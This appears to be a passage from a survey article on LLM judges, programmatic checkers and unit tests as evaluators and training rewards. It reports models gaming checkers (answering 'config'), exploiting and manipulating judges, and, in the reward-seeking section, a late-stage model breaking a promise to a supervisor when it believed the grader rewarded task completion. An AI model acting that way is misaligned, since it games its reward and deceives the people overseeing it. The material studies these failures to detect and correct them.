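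To test for position bias, Xu and colleagues swapped the two responses, and they report that TIR-Judge's accuracy changed by at most two points. But their own figures show a change of 3.3 points for the 4B TIR-Judge-Zero on IFBench, from 70.3% to 73.6%. They also don't report how often the swap changed a verdict, and accuracy would stay the same if as many verdicts became wrong as became right.

### Picking the best of several responses

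A better judge should also be better at best-of-N selection. Xu and colleagues had several models write multiple responses to each problem (16 on the AIME mathematics competition), and TIR-Judge picked one response per problem by a knockout of pairwise comparisons. A majority vote takes the most common final answer without a judge. The table gives the number of tasks solved for four of the 13 combinations of test and model.

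| Test and model | One attempt | Majority vote | RRM 7B picks | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems), Qwen 2.5 32B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems), Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 24 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| BigCodeBench (1,139 coding tasks), DeepSeek-Coder | 285 | 328 | 379 | 448 |
| IFEval (541 instructions), Qwen 2.5 32B | 425 | 436 | 436 | 465 |

Across all four models on AIME 2024, the answers chosen by TIR-Judge solved 6.7 percentage points more problems than those chosen by RRM. All of this gain came from the two weaker models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. For the two stronger reasoning models, the judges tied, and a majority vote did as well or better. The judges also tied on the stronger models on AIME 2025. These models solve most problems on the first try, which leaves few mistakes for a judge to correct. With 30 problems, a difference of one or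 two also means little.

The coding and instruction results are based on more tasks and are more convincing. TIR-Judge picked better responses than RRM for every model on both tests. The 4B version did about as well as the 8B one, and sometimes better.

TIR-Judge was also faster than the text-only reasoning judges in the researchers' comparison, even though it had to wait for programs to run. It could count with a line of Python instead of a long written passage, and its training favoured short records with few tool calls.

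### Trained tool judges since TIR-Judge

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to check mathematical solutions in two directions. The forward check splits the solution into steps and tests whether each follows from the one before, running Python where needed. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem, so it could catch a solution whose algebra is correct but whose answer is a negative number of apples.

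Two prompted agents, one for each direction, first produced 15,000 example checks. A single Qwen3-4B model learned both roles from these examples, then trained with RL on 50,000 more. It received +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and no extra reward for clean code. Because the algorithm subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread, +1 and −1 have the same effect as 1 and 0.

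In the test, the judge picked one of 128 solutions per problem:

| Judge | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in text | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores each step without tools | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| AgentV-RL 4B | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

The paper's headline result is AgentV-RL's 25.2% lead over reward models that output only a number. Its lead over the same Qwen model reasoning in text is much smaller, at 6.6 points on MATH500, and some of that may come from the training instead of the tools. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the step-by-step scorer without tools did better than AgentV-RL. On MATH500, AgentV-RL improved steadily when it had more solutions to choose from, rising from 73.8% with 32 to 79.0% with 128. Some weaker scorers got worse, presumably because a larger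 pool contains more wrong solutions that can fool them.

Other projects from 2026 extend the approach beyond Python. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026) combines RL with repeated searching to judge long medical, legal and academic texts. The resulting judge consistently beat versions that answered in a single turn. The searching targets the factual checking that TIR-Judge could not do.

*RLAR* (2026) has an agent assemble a set of scoring tools for training other models. For objective tasks, the agent considers up to five ways of checking a response and writes the best one as a Python script. For tasks that depend on taste or values, it searches a public model library for a small reward model, downloads it and turns it into a tool. RLAR reuses its scripts, so a mistake in one can affect every response it scores, whereas TIR-Judge writes a new program for each judgment, so a faulty one affects a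 single verdict.

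## Programmatic checks that pass bad answers or fail good ones

A checker can work as designed and still pass a useless answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request, and it answered with a full explanation that three judges scored 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker passed this reply, but the judges gave it 2.00.

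NSVIF accepted bad responses because its programs tested altered copies of them. Here the program tested the real response and counted correctly, but it didn't check whether the response explained anything.

### Constraint scores and quality among leading models

The constraint came from IFBench, a set of 300 requests with added constraints that programs can check. (Peng and colleagues' set of response pairs is a different dataset with the same name.) The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the IFBench constraint score alone to rate how well models follow instructions.

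Yoon and colleagues gave leading models the same requests with and without the constraints. All of the models answered well without the constraints. Adding them lowered the quality of every model's answers, and it fell most for the models that satisfied the constraints most often.

Some trade-off between following constraints and answering well would appear even if every model did its best, because a model that follows a constraint may have to leave out something it would normally include. This pattern therefore doesn't prove that the models cut corners. Training experiments give clearer evidence because they compare the same model before and after training.

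### What happens when the checker supplies the reward

Yoon and colleagues trained three small models. They trained two of them both with and without built-in reasoning, for a total of five versions. The training set had 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and the reward was the share of constraints that the response met. They also trained each version with a corrected reward, which they call CALIF. The table shows IFBench averages over the five versions.

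| | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Trained on checker rewards | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Trained with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on checker rewards produced reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function in which no word appeared more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short explanation that met the limit and scored 7 for quality. After training, its entire response was "config", which scored 1. Another prompt asked for definitions of four musical terms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four terms after the right markers but defined none of them.

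The constraints themselves can't explain all of the decline. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points where responses met the constraints both before and after training, and by 2.05 where they met them only after training. Quality fell most on prompts with constraints about individual words, which were also the hardest to satisfy, and responses to those prompts became much shorter.

Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in the publicly released Olmo 3 models. In all three pairs they compared, the model satisfied more constraints after RL but gave worse answers. The RL also covered other tasks, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the checkers caused the pattern.

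### Rewarding likely answers without rewarding repetition

The correction starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and response y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so only the other two terms matter. The first, p(c | y, x), is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which a checker measures. The second, p(y | x), is the probability of the response given the request without the constraints. The word "config" is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation, but a reward based only on the checker leaves out the second term.

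Yoon and colleagues estimate the second term by averaging the log-probabilities that the model, as it was before training, assigns to the tokens in the response. Simply adding a bonus for likely text led to a different kind of reward hacking. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to repeat phrases because repeated text is easy to predict. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

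CALIF therefore rewards a range of likelihoods. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The program calculates how likely each would be as an answer to the request alone. The constrained response normally sets the lower limit and the unconstrained one the upper limit. A new response that meets all its constraints then earns:

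| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the range | 1 |
| Within the range | 1.1 |
| Above the range | 0 |

Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect, because RL compares attempts at the same prompt. If all eight attempts meet the constraints and four of them fall within the range, the average reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The advantages are then +1 and −1, so training strongly favours the four more natural answers. However, if only one attempt meets the constraints, training still reinforces it, even if it contains nothing but "config".

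Both limits proved necessary. Qwen3-1.7B's quality fell to 2.16 without the lower limit, the same as with checker rewards alone, and to 3.51 without the upper one. A more common remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A penalty strong enough to keep quality at its original 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, barely above the 22.22 before training. CALIF reached a constraint satisfaction of 28.78 with a quality of 4.01.

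CALIF achieved less than half the gain in constraint satisfaction that checker rewards did, but it carried over better to other tests. On three benchmarks with wider criteria, it improved 40 of 45 results, while checker rewards alone improved 14.

CALIF also can't distinguish a true answer from a familiar false one. "The sky is blue because it reflects the colour of the ocean" is a natural answer to the question, so a model may well assign it as high a probability as the correct explanation.

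### How far to trust the quality scores

All these quality scores come from text-only judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the leading models' responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored the trained models'. Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings, and the three additional benchmarks also use language-model judges.

The judges' prompt asks for depth, thorough coverage and creativity, which favours long answers even when the user's constraint calls for a short one. It is also unclear whether the score covers the constraints, because the paper describes quality as how well a response answers the request, but the prompt tells the judge to consider how well it meets the constraints too. The score would partly measure the same thing as the checker if the judge saw the constraints, but a judge that didn't see them might take a required "!?!?" for a mistake.

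Length alone can't explain the results, because the repetitive responses were more than three times as long as the originals and scored lower. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared responses from the two training methods in both orders. It preferred CALIF's in 1,065 of 1,500 pairs and the other method's in 222, and the rest counted as ties. Comparing in both orders protects against position bias, but the same model also gave the scores, so any other biases it has could affect both results.

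The decline in quality is almost certainly real, since "config" clearly explains nothing. The average drop of 1.55 points is much less certain without human ratings. The judges noticed empty answers that the checkers passed, but GPT-4.1's results on VIFBENCH suggest that judges would be a poor replacement for the checkers.

### Good answers that checkers misread

Checkers also reject good answers, often because they parse a response's layout incorrectly. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, by Mariya Vasileva, tests models on up to twelve constraints at a time and scores every response with programs. An audit of an early version re-examined all 55,962 failures and found 5,733 questionable verdicts, about one in ten.

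Nearly two thirds of these rejections involved notes or comments that models had added to their answers. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j", then add a note saying that it had avoided "j". Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on banned letters. The instruction allowed no exceptions, so these rejections were literally correct, but a user could just delete the note. Other rejections were plainly wrong. The program counted the full stop in "1." as the end of a sentence, and it accepted only one solution to each logic puzzle, although 106 of the 189 had several.

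To exclude the notes, Vasileva told models to put the final answer between markers and scored only the text inside them. But some models quoted the instruction, including its markers, before they answered, so the program scored the quotation instead of the answer.

A second audit found this fault, which affected at least 7,581 scored rows. Claude Opus 4.6 read samples of responses that had narrowly failed, and Vasileva checked each problem it reported by hand. The audit also found that the program for reading puzzle solutions couldn't handle responses with more than one block of data. This caused 1,051 correct solutions to be rejected, 19% of all failures on those puzzles. Some models were affected more than others, and correcting the errors would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on the puzzles from 15% to 59%.

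Vasileva fixed three of the four faults from the second audit and rescored the responses before the final analysis. The fourth fault, in the program that reads ordered lists, remains. About 27% of the sampled answers marked as failing the ordered-list constraint were correct.

The second audit covered only failures, so it could not find false accepts, but a separate review of passing responses did. When the instruction asked for a certain number of code blocks, 82% of the passing responses contained empty blocks, although according to the paper the checker requires blocks to be non-empty.

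Another task asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote seven different sentences but failed because two of the three pairs that should have matched in length differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Much of the evidence on unit tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, a change to the project's code. The patch passes if it satisfies the project's older tests and the tests that came with the human developers' own fix. The developers wrote these newer tests to confirm their fix, not to catch every mistake another patch might make.

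In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a program that must convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. To find such gaps, the researchers had a language model write plausible but wrong patches, then add tests that would reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed before. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

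The new tests can be wrong too. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 problems and found that 53 had new tests that depended on details of the human fix. They revised or removed these before the main evaluation, but the 20% figure is still accurate only if the remaining tests are fair. Earlier estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and a manual check of an early agent that found 12.75%.

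Some patches pass every test but are still not good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches to their projects without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had actually merged. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written, which unit tests aren't meant to measure. The models also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would.

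Passing can be a much better sign of correctness when the tests aim to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) draws partly on programming contests with such tests. Experienced programmers checked 100 passing patches for the benchmark and concluded that passing reliably indicated correctness.

Weak tests can also undermine training. In *Themis* (unrelated to the reward model of that name), Ye, Liu and colleagues trained a 7B coding model on 10,000 problems with poor tests. So many wrong programs passed that nearly every attempt soon earned the full reward. When all attempts earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns almost nothing. Its average score on three coding benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 56.7. Removing easy and thinly tested problems brought it to 57.7, and generating better tests for the remaining problems brought it to 58.8.

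The better tests relied on a known correct solution. A language model wrote programs that generate inputs, and the correct solution supplied the expected outputs. With the strongest model, these tests caught 95.6% of a set of wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for the original tests of another training set. A judge evaluating a new program usually has no such solution to run.

### Unit tests that reject right programs

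OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description. One set of tests called a function named "get_annotation". The description didn't give this name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

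Tests like this favour models that have memorised the human fix. On another problem, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled the option from the project's release notes and passed.

Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. If all the other problems were sound, the rate would be 82 of 500, or 16%. METR's reviewers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one.

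OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests miss incomplete fixes. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If the estimate is right, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so a high score doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound.

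### Dividing the work and testing the checker

In the bookshop example, where an order will arrive on Monday instead of Friday, the reply "Sorry! Monday." passes the two lines of Python that check the word limit and the banned letter. A judge that considers only the tone might pass it too, so the judge should also check whether a customer who saw only this message would understand what has changed. The judge shouldn't recount words or letters, and a reply should have to pass both the code and the judge.

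Before relying on the code, a developer can run it on replies chosen to cause trouble:

| Reply | Verdict of the two lines of Python | Right verdict on the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| An empty message | Pass | Fail |
| "Sorry! Monday." | Pass | Fail |
| A good fifteen-word message with a dash between spaces | Fail, because the dash counts as a word | Pass |
| A good message followed by "(No letter e used.)" | Fail | Depends on whether the user minds the note |

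The first two replies show what the judge has to catch, and the third shows a fault in the code. The last reply's score depends on what the instruction means, which the developer should decide before scoring anything.

These examples need to include both good and bad replies. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the people who selected the problems for SWE-bench Verified checked only whether tests wrongly rejected good patches. The tests could therefore still accept bad ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checks sets of unit tests for both kinds of error by running them on patches already known to be right or wrong.

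Invented examples won't cover everything that models write, so someone also has to read real responses that the checker accepted and rejected. The samples should come from every model being compared, because a fault like the one in the puzzle checker can hurt one model far more than another. Responses that narrowly failed and unusually short ones that passed deserve the most attention. A language model can do the first reading, as in Vasileva's audit, but a person should confirm the faults it reports.

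If the checker supplies a training reward, people have to keep reading samples during training. A sample from before training would have included the short explanation of the Python function, but "config" would have appeared only in a later one.

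## Using judges as the reward when training other models

Training against a program that checked constraints produced answers like "config", which met the constraints but explained nothing. A judge would reject that answer, but a judge accurate enough to measure a model can still fail as a reward, because training makes the responses it overrates more common.

### How much a judge overrates its own pick

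In the simplest case, the quality of a model's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. This judge picks the better of two random responses 75% of the time. It also measures a model's average quality well, because the errors cancel out over thousands of responses.

Now suppose the judge picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, and the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen response therefore scores on average 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5, above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of that 2.5, and the response is only about 1.25 better than average.

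| Responses to choose from | Score of the pick | Quality of the pick | Quality if the judge made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The pick is still better than average, which fits TIR-Judge's success at best-of-N selection. In this simple case, choosing from more responses always helps.

Training a model with a judge as the reward can turn out worse than the judge's test results suggest, for two reasons. First, the judge's errors include biases, which don't cancel out across prompts. Second, training changes the model, which may start to write responses it hardly ever wrote before. The judge's errors on those can be much larger than on any response in the set developers used to test the judge.

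Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express this as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when the part of the reward that comes from the judge's bias grows during training while true quality stays flat or falls. In practice nobody can observe bias and quality separately, so researchers added known biases to the reward. One judge scored each response normally, and a second added 0.5 if the response had a certain feature, such as particular words or a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the total and also tracked the first judge's score. In six of eight runs, the total kept rising while the first judge's score stalled or fell.

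Models learned to exploit a judge's bias sooner when the feature it favoured tended to accompany good answers. On instruction-following tasks, they began exploiting a bias towards certain words after about 116 steps and one towards a layout after about 301. Early in training, responses with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, while responses with the layout were slightly less likely. A bias towards something that usually accompanies quality is also harder to find by testing the judge, because it only slightly lowers the judge's measured accuracy.

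After training with the most damaging planted bias, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the responses, the model trained with that bias scored 10.5, slightly above its original 10.3, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed the damage.

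### How developers turn verdicts into rewards

RL compares several responses to the same prompt, so pairwise verdicts can serve directly as rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare each of eight responses with the other seven, and used each response's share of wins as its reward. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, and training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores.

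With a rubric, the judge decides on each criterion separately, and a program adds up the points:

reward = points for the criteria met / total points

For the question about the sky, a rubric might give five points for correct physics, three for staying within twelve words and two for plain language. Response B breaks only the word limit, so it should score 7/10. A judge that overlooks the length gives it 10/10, the same as response A.

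Developers also combine judges with programs. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small Python tools. The model earns one reward when a copy of itself uses the tool to answer questions with known answers, and a separate one from a judge that scores the tool's quality. A program can then change the judge's reward, setting it to −0.5 if the code has a syntax error and halving it if the code doesn't match the tool's description.

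Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained a 4B agent to find and call online tools. Programs check the format of each step, whether the plan calls the tools in a workable order, and whether the agent found and used the right ones. A judge, Qwen3-235B, reads the task, the tools' results and the final answer, and gives three verdicts:

- Quality: the answer completes everything the user asked for.
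- Faithfulness: the tools' results support what the answer attributes to them.
- Utility: the tools returned enough evidence for the task.

An answer that passes all three earns 1.5, and one with unsupported claims earns 0 or less. The agent is rewarded for a good plan only if its answer earns more than 0. When the researchers removed this condition, success on one benchmark fell from 49.7% to 40.6%. They suggest that the agent could then earn rewards for tidy plans that left out tools the task needed.

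### What 100 labelled cases can establish

Yue and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 recordings of agents' work. The judge agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about utility. They conclude that the judge provides a reliable reward.

The check shows that the judge can do the task roughly as intended, since a judge that misunderstood its instructions would probably have scored much lower. But with 100 cases, the 95% interval is about 81% to 94% for the first figure and about 72% to 87% for the last.

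The full reward depends on all three verdicts, and given these figures, all three could be right in anywhere from 53 to 81 of the 100 cases. If the errors were independent, they would all be right in about 60. Some mistakes don't change the reward, because several combinations of verdicts earn the same amount, but a mistaken verdict on an otherwise perfect answer lowers the reward by at least one point.

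The paper doesn't report how many of the human labels were "yes", so readers can't calculate kappa or compare the judge with one that always accepts. It also doesn't separate false accepts from false rejects, which affect training differently. A judge that wrongly rejects one good answer in five slows training, but if it wrongly accepts one kind of bad answer, the model learns to write that kind of answer.

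A larger sample of the same kind would narrow the intervals, but only answers from late in training can show how the judge scores what the agent has learned to write, as is also true of checker rewards.

API-Bank, which is scored by a program, provides some outside evidence of what the agent learned. The agent's accuracy in calling tools rose from 43.5% before RL to 58.0% after, so it did learn something useful, but the number of tasks it completed rose only from 10 to 12 out of 50.

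### Training against one judge and measuring with a stronger one

Several experiments from 2026 use a cheap judge to reward a model during training and regularly have a better judge score the same responses. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both scored Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,000 other medical questions.

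Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A developer who watched only the training judge would have continued training, because the rewards stayed high throughout.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one judge's scores fell while the other's rose, because it would only shift one judge's scores up or down. Claude could still have been marking responses down for some harmless habit that the model picked up in training. No human ratings rule this out, but the researchers also found that responses from late in training had become more alike and followed a template.

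A better training judge helps a lot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and checked both judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

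| | GPT-4o-mini as reward | GPT-OSS-120B as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the whole panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the whole panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
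| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Still rising at 0.316 |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on only about one in six medical criteria, but by the end of training about two thirds of its new credits were wrong. Some of this would happen even if the model were not exploiting the judge. A credit counts as new if the judge gives it at one check but did not at the check before, which can happen by chance, and wrong credits make up a larger share of new ones once the model has few real improvements left to make. The drop in HealthBench scores is better evidence that the responses got worse.

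Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They marked a two-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only one part, gave credit for a point the response never stated, or accepted a related statement in place of the one the rubric required.

### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the panel of three judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it.

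When answers were scored on a seven-point scale without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics' criteria. Those that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. The model learned to mention more, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

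This doesn't prove that overall scores make better rewards than rubrics, because nobody in this experiment trained a model on the panel's overall preference, which might have exposed different weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues also found that recent judges penalize padding, so the panel may have preferred the original model partly because its responses were shorter. The rise in false claims is harder to dismiss, and a rubric that gave more weight to errors would address it directly.

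### Reasoning before scoring

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge is safer to train against if it reasons before scoring. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores, some directly and some after reasoning in writing, then used each judge to train three other models for up to 1,200 steps. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha on separate responses.

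| Training judge | Agreement with the stronger judge | Stronger judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned through RL alone | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the stronger judge, then RL | 0.893 | Kept rising |

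Rubrics gave the 14B judge slightly higher agreement than the best reasoning judge, but the models trained against it still learned to exploit it. Agreement on ordinary responses was therefore a poor guide to how well a judge would work as a reward. Using larger judges without reasoning only delayed this exploitation. Among the reasoning judges, one that wrote about 980 tokens before scoring led to better results than one that wrote about 43.

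The researchers read the responses and found that the models trained with reasoning judges had learned to manipulate the stronger judge as well. One of them also manipulated a public benchmark's judge. The rising curve in the last row therefore doesn't show that the responses improved.

The way the judges learned to reason may help explain this. Models did well with the stronger judge only when they were trained against judges that had copied its reasoning. Those judges may also share its blind spots, in which case a response that fools one is likely to fool the other. The experiment had no human ratings, so it can't show whether reasoning judges lead to better responses than judges without reasoning.

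### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can exploit a judge without knowing that the judge exists, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A model can also learn to work out what the grader, the automatic process that scores it, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do the task.

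In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believed about the grader and measuring how its behaviour changed. To change the belief, they trained the model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described the grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because the model might not believe it or might recognize a test. The documents covered what people or graders preferred but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. A longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details.

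A single belief would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may assume that users like them too. Each set of documents therefore gave the grader and a rival, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. A second copy of the model learned the reverse, and the measure is

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the rival prefers them

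The researchers applied this to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, models from later stages followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps between pairs that excluded the grader changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authorities.

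Another test involves honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
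|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done, about as often as before it had seen the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it mostly honest, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave the same pattern.

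To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently noticed that the gpt-oss-120b model took up cheating more readily.

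The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but results were mixed on two other sets of tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, so the experiment doesn't directly test training against a language-model judge. But if a model learns to seek a judge's approval, correcting the judge's known mistakes won't remove that goal, and the model may look for other mistakes to exploit.

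### How well the proposed remedies work

One remedy is to change the reward during training so that the model can't rely on a fixed weakness. Yang and colleagues' method, rubric dropout, leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. Late in training, Claude's average score on the science questions was 57.4% with half the criteria left out, compared with 50.4% without dropout. But scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have worked better, if the developers could recognize the peak.

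Tam and colleagues instead update part of their scoring system, periodically replacing the copy of the model that tries out each tool with the latest version. This keeps the copy competent enough to use the new tools, but the copy probably shares the model's blind spots. Their tasks have known answers, which limits the harm, but essays and medical advice lack that safeguard.

A held-out judge, which never supplies the reward, can show when to stop training. It doesn't have to score every response, so developers can use a better model. This approach worked for Yang and colleagues and for Mahmoud and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues' stronger judge offered no protection. Using the held-out judge's scores to choose between many versions of a model also brings back the selection effect, since the winner is chosen partly because this judge overrates it.

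Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how probable the same model finds those answers without the rubric. The answers become more probable as the model learns to do what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. But the measure tracks the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

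A judge that runs code or looks up facts avoids some of the mistakes a model in training could exploit, but the experiments with checker rewards showed that tools protect only the parts of the task they test.

By reading about 100 responses, people caught the problem that Liu and colleagues' stronger judge had missed. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 3% of responses, but only a 10% chance if the fault affects 0.1%. Each check needs a new sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that was repeatedly adjusted against the same ten labelled cases and ended up fitting them better than it fitted human judgment in general.

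Human ratings can also help predict how far training can safely follow a judge's scores. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses human ratings of 480 summaries to predict how much the average human rating of another 1,120 would improve if summaries with high judge scores became slightly more common. It reweights existing summaries without training a model, so it can't predict what would happen if training produced new kinds of response.

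Reading responses also won't identify a model that behaves well only because it expects a grader to reward it. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing models for this at several stages of training. Their method relies on planted beliefs and may stop working on models that notice them.

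## Whether judges can oversee models stronger than themselves

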